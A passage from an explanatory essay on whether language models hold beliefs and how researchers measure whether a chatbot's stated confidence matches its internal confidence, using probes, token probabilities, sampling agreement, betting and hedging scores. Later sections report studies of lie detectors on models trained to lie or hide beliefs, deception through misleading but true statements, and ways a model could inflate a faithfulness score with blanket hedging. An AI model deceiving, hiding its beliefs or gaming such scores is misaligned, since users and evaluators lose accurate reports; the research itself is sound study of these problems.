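Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four conditions. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and behaviour reliably changed when the researchers altered the activations that the probes had identified. Probes trained on varied data gave consistent readings across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. This is better evidence than Keeling and Street had in 2024, although it supports belief-like states more clearly than exact degrees of belief.

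The accuracy condition complicates research on honesty because the probe that best predicts the truth may indicate what is true even when the model believes otherwise. A sincere misconception would then look like a lie, as it does when researchers judge honesty by an answer key. Herrmann and Levinstein treat true beliefs as a starting point for developing methods that can also detect false ones. Until such methods work, a mismatch between a model's statement and the output of a probe trained to predict the truth is weak evidence of dishonesty.

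### Changing answers and many characters

One reason for doubt is that a model's probabilities can change with the wording of a question. Keeling and Street note that a model can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", which are the same question. If the two numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, it isn't clear which is the model's credence. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a related objection from Murray Shanahan and others that it is hard to see a model as pursuing a unified goal when slight changes in a prompt can make it behave very differently.

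People's answers also depend on how someone phrases a question, and we still say that they have beliefs. So instability alone doesn't rule out beliefs, though a credence that moved by 0.3 with every trivial rewording would explain very little. Some changes reflect learning rather than instability, as when a chatbot goes from 90% to 8% after reading the ferry timetable. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's fixed weights may store its standing representations while its activations hold current ones, which change during a conversation. We should therefore compare a statement with the credence the model has when it makes that statement.

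Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether models' beliefs stay consistent as a conversation gets longer. They used multiple-choice questions on which every option was acceptable, so that a model's skill at finding right answers couldn't affect the result. Size alone didn't make models more consistent.

Another objection is that models' probabilities are inconsistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that the ferry's summer timetable is in force, a 90% chance that the ferry runs if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance that the ferry runs should then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the model gives 80%, its answers break the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on this law and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold between them. Persistent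 incoherence occurred on particular questions and was a sign that the model's answer was wrong.

That pattern suggests that incoherence may be a local fault rather than proof that models have no credences. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that exact coherence is rare, but argues that probability theory is still useful for measuring how far a model departs from it. Human credences aren't perfectly coherent either. How much incoherence is too much depends partly on how far attributing credences to a model still helps to predict what it will do.

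The role-play objection is harder to answer by comparing models with people. A user can ask the same chatbot to answer as a cautious scientist or as a 1950s harbour master who is certain that the ferry runs. The usual helpful assistant is arguably another character, shaped by training and by the deploying company's instructions. When it says "I am 80% sure", the credence might belong to the underlying model, to the assistant in general, or to the assistant in that conversation.

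One reply is that a single set of beliefs can underlie many characters. An actor playing a quack doctor can recommend a cure she knows is useless. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model trying to deceive people would also do better with true beliefs, so the same representation could guide both honest and dishonest characters. If a probe gave the same reading for the ferry whether the scientist or the harbour master was speaking, that would suggest a shared credence, while a reading that changed with the character would suggest that the credence belongs to the character.

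But the probe might be detecting something else, such as what most people in the harbour master's time would have accepted. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that properties like "believed by most Westerners" can pass coherence tests just as truth can. The MASK benchmark uses neutral conversations as a practical baseline for a model's beliefs, but what the default assistant says in them may not match what the underlying model represents as true.

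### Honesty with no credences, or only rough ones

If models have no beliefs of any kind, a chatbot that says "80% sure" is neither honest nor dishonest about its confidence, because the equation *s* = *c* has no value for *c*. Researchers could still compare the statement with a signal inside the model, and this might help them predict errors, but a mismatch wouldn't mean that the chatbot had misreported a belief. The world-relative standard would still apply, and so would the evidence-relative standard, as long as we could say what information the system had.

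Keeling and Street leave open the possibility that a model instead has beliefs without degrees. Such a model could be honest or dishonest in saying that the ferry runs, because the claim would match or contradict what it took to be true. But "I am 70% sure" would describe a state it didn't have. Work on lying would still apply to this model, while work on faithful uncertainty would need a different basis.

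If models have rough credences, we can replace the single number *c* with a range from *l* to *u* and measure how far the statement falls outside it:

$$\text{gap} = \max(l - s,\; s - u,\; 0)$$

Suppose a model's credence about the ferry ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 across reasonable ways of asking. A statement of 70% falls within that range, so it has no gap, while one of 95% overstates the model's confidence by at least 0.15. But 70% still suggests more precision than the model has, so "probably" or "60 to 80%" would be a better report. If the range ran from 0.1 to 0.9, almost any number would pass, and passing would be weak evidence of honesty. The most honest answer would then be that the model has no settled view.

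When credences are fragmented and depend on the conversation or the character, honesty has to be relative to that setting. A chatbot that says 80% in one conversation and 50% in another may be honest both times if its credence really differs. Yet a user who hears "80% sure" will probably assume that the answer would have been the same if she had worded the question slightly differently. For this sort of reason, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* distinguishes the strength of a belief from its stability. A model can have a credence of 0.8 in each of two claims when an irrelevant remark would change only one of those credences, and the user can't tell from the percentage alone whether the credence is stable.

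## How can a model's internal confidence be measured?

To check whether a chatbot's statement matches its belief, researchers need a numerical proxy for its credence. Different researchers derive this from the probabilities the model assigns to words, from its activations, or from what it does when it can place a bet or look something up. Papers often call all of these measures "confidence", but they can differ enough on a single answer to change whether the chatbot is judged honest.

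### One answer, several numbers

Suppose a model answers "Who directed *Fight Club*?" with "David Fincher" and states a confidence of 80%. The question comes from Keeling and Street, but the figures are invented. The model starts its answer with "David" with probability 0.60, "Quentin" with 0.18, "Fincher" with 0.12 and "Sofia" with 0.10. After "David", it continues with "Fincher" 90% of the time and "Lynch" 10%. It always follows "Quentin" with "Tarantino" and "Sofia" with "Coppola". Each word counts as one token.

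The most direct measure is the probability of the answer's tokens. For a question *x* and an answer with tokens *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>L</sub>*, it is

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

which here is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. The product shrinks with every token, so Keeling and Street calculate that a 50-word text gets a probability of about 0.000014 even if each word has a probability of 0.8. To correct for length, Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

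$$\text{likelihood} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

This gives √0.54 ≈ 0.73. For multiple-choice questions, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, take only the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the options and rescale them to add up to 1. They treat the results as a proxy for the model's uncertainty and warn that such probabilities can be miscalibrated.

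Another weakness of token probability is that it measures confidence in only one wording of a free-form answer. The model would answer just "Fincher" 12% of the time, and neither 0.54 nor 0.73 reflects those answers.

Agreement among repeated samples, a measure of output consistency, avoids this problem. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, drew 100 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They compared these with the answer the model gives at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the likeliest word. Another model judged which answers meant the same, and the confidence was the share that matched:

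$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of samples that match the answer}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

In the example, about 66 of 100 samples would name Fincher, for an agreement of 0.66. This figure depends on how the researcher draws the samples. Many systems use "top-*p*" sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.5, the model would always answer "David Fincher", and the agreement would be 1. Agreement also can't reveal a lie that the model has learned to tell every time, because all the samples would match.

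Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The researcher groups answers that mean the same, adds up the probabilities within each group *g*, and calculates

$$H = -\sum_{g} p(g)\,\log p(g)$$

The groups here are Fincher (0.66), Tarantino (0.18), Coppola (0.10) and Lynch (0.06), so *H* ≈ 0.98. It would be 0 if every answer meant the same thing and 1.39 if the four directors were equally likely. Without grouping, the entropy would be 1.29, because "Fincher" and "David Fincher" would count as different answers. Zhang and colleagues instead average −log *p*(*g*) over the groups without weighting them by probability, which would give 1.81. Semantic entropy values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

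Entropy measures how spread out all the answers are and doesn't give a probability for the one the user saw. A researcher could rescale it to between 0 and 1 by calculating 1 − *H*/1.39 = 0.29, but the result isn't a credence in Fincher. Zhang and colleagues only check whether semantic entropy falls as stated confidence rises.

Finally, researchers can show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. This measure, known as P(True), is the probability of "true" as a share of the two permitted replies:

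$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{“T”})}{p(\text{“T”}) + p(\text{“F”})}$$

If the model gives "T" a probability of 0.80 and "F" 0.05, P(True) is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or about 0.94. P(True) is still close to a self-report, even though the researcher reads a probability instead of a percentage in the text. A model that has learned to affirm its answers may give "T" a high probability for that reason alone.

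| Measure | Value for "David Fincher" | Stated 0.80 minus the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.54 | +0.26 |
| Likelihood corrected for length | 0.73 | +0.07 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.66 | +0.14 |
| Semantic entropy, rescaled | 0.29 | +0.51 |
| P(True) | 0.94 | −0.14 |

The model's "80%" overstates its confidence according to four of these measures and understates it according to P(True). The first four all come from the same word probabilities but measure different things, so more samples wouldn't make them agree.

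### Reading activations and choices

A probe skips the model's words and reads its activations. In Tran's version, *h* is the average of the last layer's activations over the answer's tokens, after rescaling, and the probe's output is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v \cdot h}}$$

where the weights *v* are those that best predict whether the model's answers are right. The probe can then give a number for a new answer without an answer key.

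Choices offer a different kind of evidence. Suppose a prediction market prices a claim at *m*, and a gambler with credence *c* thinks it more likely than that. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she does best by staking a fraction *f* of her money on the claim, so a researcher who sees the stake can work back to the credence:

$$f = \frac{c - m}{1 - m}, \qquad c = m + f(1 - m)$$

In an example from Pal and colleagues' prompts, a bettor with $100 and a credence of 0.554 stakes $18.30 at a price of 0.454. If her utility were linear in money, she should stake everything, and her bet would show only whether her credence was above or below the price.

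A model's decision to call a search tool shows even less about its confidence, because the decision also depends on how low that confidence must be before the model searches. Researchers can still check whether a model searches more often when its measured confidence is lower.

### Do models act on their measured confidence?

Pal and colleagues tested this with seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The betting test used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence either as a number it stated or as the probability it gave to "T" over "F". In a separate prompt, they gave the model the market price and $100 to bet.

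At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own confidence favoured, and for the GPT models the share was often below half. The task itself wasn't too hard for the models, since all of them except Gemma always chose the right side when the same researchers offered mispriced bets on a fair coin. The bets were also consistent, with a correlation of about 90% between a model's choices under linear and logarithmic utility.

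Deference to the market can't explain the mismatch, because a model that moved its estimate towards the market price would bet less but on the same side. The "T" or "F" measure leaves no room for reasoning, so a model may reach a new estimate when it reasons about the bet. That would explain only part of the mismatch, because the bets also contradicted numbers that the models had stated after an analysis.

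In the tool test, the models answered 400 trivia questions, then saw the same questions again and were offered a search tool that would give "reliably correct answers", to use only if unsure. Some models still didn't search when their measured confidence was near zero. Pal and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model answered without searching. A perfectly consistent model scores +1. Most scores were positive but well below +1, and two were about zero: Mistral's with stated confidence and Llama's with P(True). The score reflects only the order of the groups, so a model whose search rate rose from 10% to 11% as its confidence fell could also get +1.

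In another test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether it kept the answer. A model should keep its answer more often when it is more confident. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored +0.64 when confidence was measured by agreement among samples, which means it mostly kept its confident answers. For the same behaviour on the same questions, it scored −0.89 when confidence was measured by P(True), which means it mostly abandoned them.

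In the user-challenge test, agreement among samples matched the behaviour of three open models better than P(True) did, with an average score of 0.61 compared with 0.41. Pal and colleagues used agreement only for those models in that test, so its score can't be fairly compared with the averages over all the tests, which were 0.47 for P(True) and similar true-or-false probabilities and 0.36 for stated confidence. Good calibration was a poor guide to which models would act consistently, with an average correlation of only 0.17, though seven models are too few for a precise figure.

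Pal and colleagues think that the measures may miss the confidence that models act on, or that models may have no fixed confidence that guides their choices across settings. The tests don't distinguish between these explanations. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

### Four measures in one conversation

Tran tracked four measures through the same conversations. The main results are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 200 trivia questions. After the model's first answer, the user sent one of several prepared messages. One asked the model to answer again and change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. Others said the answer was right, or said it was wrong and gave either a false answer or the correct one. Tran fitted the probe on first answers and did not refit it afterward. The average changes from the first answer to the second were as follows.

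| User's message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Says the answer is right | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Says it is wrong, supplies a false answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Says it is wrong, supplies the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user asked again, the model corrected none of its wrong answers and changed only five right answers to wrong ones, but its stated confidence fell by 0.10 while likelihood rose by 0.14. A researcher who used likelihood as the benchmark would conclude that the model had started to understate its confidence or was understating it more than before.

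When the model was told its answer was right, its stated confidence fell and likelihood rose, each by as much as when it was merely asked again. Neither change looks like a change of belief, because hearing that an answer is right should make a speaker surer of it than being asked again. Tran's explanation is that likelihood reflects how fluently the model repeats itself. Stated confidence seems to depend on how long the conversation has lasted.

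The choice of measure also affects conclusions about calibration. When the user supplied a false answer, calibration error fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for stated confidence, rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for likelihood, and barely changed for P(True). The drop for stated confidence wasn't a real improvement, because average stated confidence stayed about 0.3 below the share of correct answers.

These findings are exploratory. Tran registered two hypotheses before the experiment, and the results supported neither. The exact pattern is also specific to Qwen2.5-7B. When the user asked again, likelihood rose in three of four other small models, but the probe's output fell in three, and stated confidence moved in no common direction across models. The disagreement among the measures did recur.

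Measures that respond to different messages can still be estimates of a single underlying confidence, so Tran's conclusion that they can't is a little too strong. Two thermometers can both measure the air temperature and still disagree because one hangs in the sun. But a researcher would have to know how each measure is distorted before subtracting that measure from the model's stated confidence.

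### Why a truth-trained probe can't be the benchmark

The way researchers train probes limits their value as a benchmark, even though probes don't depend on the model's choice of words. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) described this problem early, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which learn from statements labelled true or false and, as the previous section described, fail on negated sentences. Adding negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on negated scientific facts to only 53–60%, even though the probes had also trained on the positive versions of those facts.

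Better training data might fix negation, but not the deeper problem that a probe learns to predict the label it is given. Write *y* = 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. With enough data and flexibility, the probe that makes the smallest squared error outputs

$$q(h) = E[y \mid h]$$

which is the share of true statements among those that produce the activations *h*. If a researcher then puts *q* in place of the credence, the gap becomes

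$$|s - q(h)| = |s - E[y \mid h]|$$

and the credence *c* has disappeared. The formula compares the statement with how often such statements are true, so the world-relative standard has returned under the name of honesty. (It could also be the evidence-relative standard, if activations count as evidence.) It measures honesty only if the model's credence already equals that share.

Suppose a model assigns a credence of 0.9 to each of 100 folklore claims, only 20 of which are true. If its activations also encode that these claims are folklore, a probe trained to predict truth can learn to output 0.2 for them. When the model honestly reports 90%, the measured gap between its report and the probe's output is 0.7, although the true gap between its report and its credence is 0. If it learned to report 20% while its credence stayed at 0.9, the measured gap would be 0 and the true gap 0.7.

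Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point with a stock forecaster who relies entirely on advice from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing everything the uncle says. The predictions contain information from the uncle, but the stocks the uncle buys show that they aren't his opinions.

Some studies use the truth of a statement, rather than a probe, as a proxy for whether a model believes it. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) does this because its models tell true test statements from false ones more than 90% of the time. As with *Alignment for Honesty*, this is reasonable for easy statements but not when a model sincerely believes something false.

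Measuring confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agree doesn't require labels. But a researcher who picks the sampling temperature or confidence measure that best predicts correct answers is using labels indirectly, and so is again selecting for accuracy.

### Probes without an answer key

One way to avoid labels is to look for a signal that is logically coherent. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Burns and colleagues, gives a probe pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If *q*<sup>+</sup> and *q*<sup>−</sup> are its outputs for the two, training minimises the average of

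$$(1 - q^+ - q^-)^2 + \min(q^+, q^-)^2$$

The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple factual statements, the probes satisfied this formula almost perfectly but were right only 50–57% of the time. Most had learned to detect the word "not". Coherence alone can't rule out such results, since the probabilities that a claim is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1.

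The method couldn't have measured how strongly the model believes a claim in any case. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 for two opposite claims incur a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 incur only 0.0001, so training pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 however confident the model is. At best, the probe can show which of the two claims the model treats as true.

### What later work has found

Probes have improved since 2023, and Mendozza and Søgaard's results suggest that large models contain belief-like states. A detector faces a harder test when a model says the opposite of what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) first tested four lie detectors on models prompted to lie. Across 31 open models, all four tended to work better on the more capable ones.

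Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models whose hidden beliefs had been checked in the reasoning they write before answering. Every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy when both kinds of case were weighted equally. This was partly because the beliefs had been checked in that same reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

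Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even for models trained to lie. Its best technique raised this only to 0.88. As a benchmark for honesty, though, asking the model has the same weakness as P(True), because it relies on the model's own account of itself.

Even a perfect detector of falsehoods would miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, a chatbot that strongly doubts that the Sunday ferry is running could say "The ferry has run on Sundays for years". If that is true, the statement contains no falsehood for a truth probe to detect.

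### What a good benchmark would need

A trustworthy measure should agree with other measures, at least on which answers the model is more confident in and on whether its confidence rises or falls. Agreement between measures calculated from the same word probabilities means little. It would be stronger evidence if a probe and the model's bets gave similar numbers, and if those numbers stayed about the same when researchers reworded the question or lengthened the conversation.

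The signal should also affect what the model does. If researchers edit the activations to raise it, the model should bet more on its answer, search less often, and defend the answer more when challenged. Tran ran no such interventions, so the link between the probe and the answers Qwen2.5-7B keeps is only a correlation. Tran describes a study by Kumaran in which changing activations in Google's Gemma models along a direction tied to stated confidence changed how often the models declined to answer.

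That result passes the causal test, but researchers had defined the signal by the model's stated confidence. A benchmark has to be independent of the report it checks. It also has to be independent of the truth label, so that it can show high confidence in something false. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt a similar requirement from the philosopher Harding, who argues that an internal state represents a property only if the state could also misrepresent that property.

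Researchers could use common misconceptions to test whether a measure of a model's internal confidence is independent of the truth. If a model repeatedly bets on a false claim and declines to look it up, the measure should show high confidence in that claim. Models trained to hide their beliefs would test whether the measure is independent of what the model reports, but researchers must first establish what those models believe. Cooney relied on the models' written reasoning, which is also something the models say.

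No candidate has yet been shown to meet all these requirements. For now, it makes sense to calculate the gap with several measures and trust its direction only when they agree. The "80%" about *Fight Club* would be inconclusive, because P(True) is above it and the other measures are below. If every measure, including the model's bets, had been below 0.5, the case that the model was overstating its confidence would be much stronger.

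## Why should stated confidence follow internal confidence?

Even if developers could measure a model's internal confidence very well, that wouldn't be a reason to make its statements match it. They could aim for calibration instead, or train the model not to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The case for matching comes mainly from two papers led by the Google researcher Gal Yona. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed that a model's wording should reflect its own uncertainty, and gave a way to score how well it does. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues defended the idea at length as a response to hallucinations, which are false answers that chatbots state as fact.

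### Scoring an answer claim by claim

In an example from the 2024 paper, a user asks a model about Barack Obama. The model calls him an American politician without any hedge, then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." For each of these claims, a second language model acts as a judge and estimates the decisiveness of the wording. To get the internal confidence, the researchers sample 20 more answers and take the share that don't contradict the claim. With *n* claims *A<sub>i</sub>*, the score is

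$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\,\text{decisiveness}(A_i) - \text{internal confidence}(A_i)\,\bigr|$$

This is 1 minus the version of the report-credence gap that researchers use for worded answers.

Suppose all 20 samples agree that Obama is an American politician, but only 12 give 1961 as his birth year and the rest give other years. The internal confidences are 1 and 0.6. If readers assign a probability of 1 to an unhedged statement and 0.5 to a hedged one, the score depends on the wording as follows.

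| Wording | Decisiveness of the two claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the birth year hedged | 1 and 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Neither hedged | 1 and 1 | 0.80 |
| Both hedged | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.70 |

A plain average of these scores favours models that are usually confident. A model that never hedges, with an internal confidence of 1 in 90 answers and 0.3 in another 10, averages 0.93 even though it states the 10 uncertain answers as if they were certain. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore sort answers into ten buckets by internal confidence, average the scores within each bucket, and give every bucket equal weight. They call the result cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). A model that never hedges gets about 0.5 if its answers are spread across all ten buckets.

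Both papers treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence. That is too low for some such models. If every claim has the same decisiveness *d*, the score is

$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

which is 0.5 when *d* is 0 or 1, but 0.75 when *d* is 0.5. So a model could go from 0.5 to 0.75 by adding "possibly" to everything, and its hedges still wouldn't show which answers to doubt. Researchers can catch this by also checking whether decisiveness rises with internal confidence, as Yona, Aharoni and Geva did. The score also leaves out questions that the model declines to answer, as *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* explains, so a model loses nothing by refusing the questions on which it would hedge badly.

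### Hedging instead of refusing

Yona and colleagues (2026) think hallucinations persist because models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising what they don't know. They conjecture that models may never separate their errors from their knowledge well enough. Besides the AUROC figures of 0.70 to 0.85, they cite a study in which models learned to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules but not to hallucinations. In their plot of results from SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while the models that made fewer errors did so by often refusing to answer. This evidence shows that the problem is hard to solve, but it can't rule out a future solution.

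In their simulation, refusing to answer when confidence was low eliminated 52% of the right answers. They drew confidence scores for 25,000 simulated answers from two overlapping distributions, one weighted toward high scores for right answers and the other toward low scores for wrong answers, and then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. They then set a cutoff below which the model gives no answer, and raised it until the model gave only 5 wrong answers per 100 questions.

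| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Model answers only above the cutoff | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Even then, about one in eight of the remaining answers is wrong. Raising the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 would reduce the loss of right answers to about 28%, and getting it below 5% would take an AUROC of at least 0.95. The values Yona and colleagues found reported for questions of this kind are all far lower than that. They say that companies often won't accept such losses, so their models answer and hallucinate.

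By hedging, the model can give all 100 answers, stating the 41 above the cutoff plainly and marking the other 59 as doubtful. The user now also gets the correct answers among those 59, which number about 39. Yona and colleagues redefine a hallucination as an error delivered without suitable qualification, so the remaining 20 or so wrong answers no longer count as hallucinations.

The redefinition accounts for part of this result, because the same 25 wrong answers still reach the user. But a user who understands the hedges is no worse off than if the model had refused. She can ignore the 59 doubtful answers and keep the same 41, or use a guess in a pub quiz and check one about a drug dose. Hedging leaves that decision to her, and she usually has more information about the stakes than the model has. A user who overlooks hedges would be safer with a model that refuses.

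The argument so far supports hedging, but the hedges could in principle follow the facts. Yona and colleagues want them to follow internal confidence because they think a model can do that. To hedge faithfully, a model only has to detect that its internal confidence is, say, 0.6 and choose suitable words, whereas avoiding all errors would require it to know when its beliefs are false. Since everything it needs to hedge faithfully is inside the system, they consider the problem solvable in principle, and they point to early progress through prompting, as in *MetaFaith* (2025), and through training. Yona, Aharoni and Geva had already argued that calibration is too demanding, because a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones can be calibrated only by hedging them all equally.

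Hedging doesn't prevent "honest mistakes", in which the model is confident but wrong. Yona and colleagues say that only more knowledge will remove them. They compare a good model to a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, even though both are sometimes wrong. They argue that a model with a search engine still needs to make this distinction, because it has to judge when to search and whether to trust a result that conflicts with what it learned in training.

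### Can a model detect its own confidence?

A system may not be able to report a signal that exists inside it. The score measures internal confidence from 20 further answers, which the model hasn't produced when it writes the first one. The model's weights determine how those answers will be distributed, but the model may not be able to work out that distribution while writing a single answer.

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models could describe the whole range of answers they might give to a question. For example, a model might say it is 75% confident that the main city of France is Paris, but that it could also be Toulouse or Marseille. To grade a description, the researchers took a new answer from the same model and removed a word. A second model guessed the missing word twice, once after reading the description and once after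 reading 50 sampled answers. If the description contains the same information as the samples, the two sets of guesses should be alike. Even advanced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, struggled to describe their own range of answers. The descriptions were good when the researchers sampled answers first and then had a model summarise them. This measures the range directly, but it requires generating many answers instead of one.

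The evidence is more encouraging for hedging a single answer, which is easier than describing the whole range. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained three small open models to hedge as they answer, with no extra sampling. With the better of two training methods, the models' cMFG on questions about obscure subjects rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. One of the models did almost as well on two other sets of questions. These scores are close to the 0.75 that blanket hedging could earn, but the models' hedges varied. One model said it was "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*, and "unlikely" that the person it named directed *Two of Us*.

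The models had evidently learned something about individual questions, though perhaps not about themselves. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could hedge whenever a question mentions someone obscure. This would raise the score because models are usually less certain about obscure people. To test for this, researchers could look for obscure facts that a model happens to know well and see whether it still hedges. They could also alter its internal state and see whether its wording changes accordingly. Yona and colleagues list causal tests like these among the open problems.

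### Belief or habit?

For Yona and colleagues, a faithful "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and a faithful "I am uncertain" means that it would probably give a conflicting one. A user can check either statement by repeating the question.

When a chatbot sounds confident about a television station, a user takes that as a sign that the claim about the station is true. The score mixes this meaning of confidence with another. Decisiveness is the probability a reader gives to the claim being true, while internal confidence is how rarely the model contradicts the claim, so the two numbers can be equal even though they measure different things.

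A learned falsehood can also score well, because the model repeats it consistently. If a company has trained its chatbot always to say that a product is safe, the flat statement "It is safe" gets a perfect score, even if the model's activations or choices suggest doubt. Yona, Aharoni and Geva say that their framework would work with other measures, such as ones based on internal representations. Such a measure might detect the doubt, but "I am confident" would then no longer mean "I would answer the same again", and users could no longer check it simply by asking again.

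### A faithful report of a poor credence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva imagine a model that learned from conspiracy channels and is now very sure of something false. Calibration could require it to say "I think so, but I'm really not sure", and they object that this would misrepresent the model's confidence. They are right, but the user would still be better off hearing that than a "certainly" that matched the model's confidence. The example is a good reason not to call calibration honesty, but it doesn't give the user a reason to prefer honesty.

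Yona and colleagues' argument that hedging is useful does rely on the facts. They consider a set of answers with an internal confidence of 60% and assume that this confidence is well calibrated, so 60% of the answers are right. Without that assumption, a faithful model can mislead users as badly as the mistaken reporter does, because its reports have the same calibration error as its internal confidence. The reports also have the same discrimination, so in the simulation the hedges would separate right answers from wrong ones no better than the refusals did.

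The assumption is often reasonable. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that language models have well-calibrated signals after their initial training on text, but become overconfident when they are trained further to be assistants. This makes it unclear which confidence an assistant should report. Suppose the original model would give an answer 60% of the time and the finished assistant gives it 95% of the time. Yona and colleagues suggest that the original model is often the best guide to what a system knows. If the assistant says 60% for that reason, it is faithful to an earlier version of itself, which the developers have preferred for the world-relative reason that it predicts errors better.

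*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar proposal but mixes the two standards. It first defines "epistemic calibration" as a match between a model's internal confidence and its language, and later as a match between its language and its "actual reliability or correctness". The two definitions agree only if the internal confidence is itself calibrated. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, addresses both standards. It calls for "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence" and for not conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than Claude has.

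### Raising the score by changing the model's confidence

The score depends on the gap between stated and internal confidence, so training can improve it by changing either one. Eikema and colleagues use the question "Who pushed Big Bird?" Suppose a model answers "Elmo" without hedging, but names Elmo in only half of its samples. Its score is 0.5. Training could raise the score to nearly 1 by teaching the model to say "possibly Elmo" or by making it name Elmo every time. The second change would make its answers more consistent without teaching it anything about Big Bird.

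Sorting answers into buckets gives limited protection against this. If training moves every answer into the top confidence bucket, and the average covers only buckets that contain answers, a model that never hedges scores nearly 1. Developers might cause this shift unintentionally, because the training that turns models into assistants tends to make them give their most likely answer more often.

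Eikema and colleagues designed their method to avoid the problem. They sampled ten answers to each question and estimated the confidence in each answer from the other nine. Then they added a matching phrase to each answer, such as "possible" for a confidence between 0.40 and 0.55 or "very likely" for one between 0.80 and 0.90, and trained the model on all the reworded answers. The rewording doesn't change the answer itself, so if the model named Elmo in half of its samples when asked who pushed Big Bird, about half of the training examples for that question name Elmo too.

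They also checked the result. They sampled 20 answers from the model before training and 20 after, grouped all of them by meaning, and calculated the total variation distance between the two distributions:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\bigl|\,p_{\text{after}}(g) - p_{\text{before}}(g)\,\bigr|$$

For example, if the shares of Elmo, Grover and Oscar went from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the shift would be 0.4. Eikema and colleagues report that the actual shift was minimal. In the one model whose accuracy they followed across all three sets of questions, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Their models therefore seem to have scored better mainly because the wording had changed. If a developer publishes only the faithfulness score, outsiders can't tell whether a better score came mainly from a change in wording.

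Training examples can also go out of date. An example that teaches a model to express doubt about a fact is right only while the model is unsure of it. Once the model has learned the fact, the example teaches it to feign uncertainty. Yona and colleagues consider this one of the main obstacles. They find it encouraging that some training methods successfully use a model's own confidence as a reward. This success suggests that the signal is usable, but rewarding confidence may also raise a model's confidence in answers that don't warrant it.

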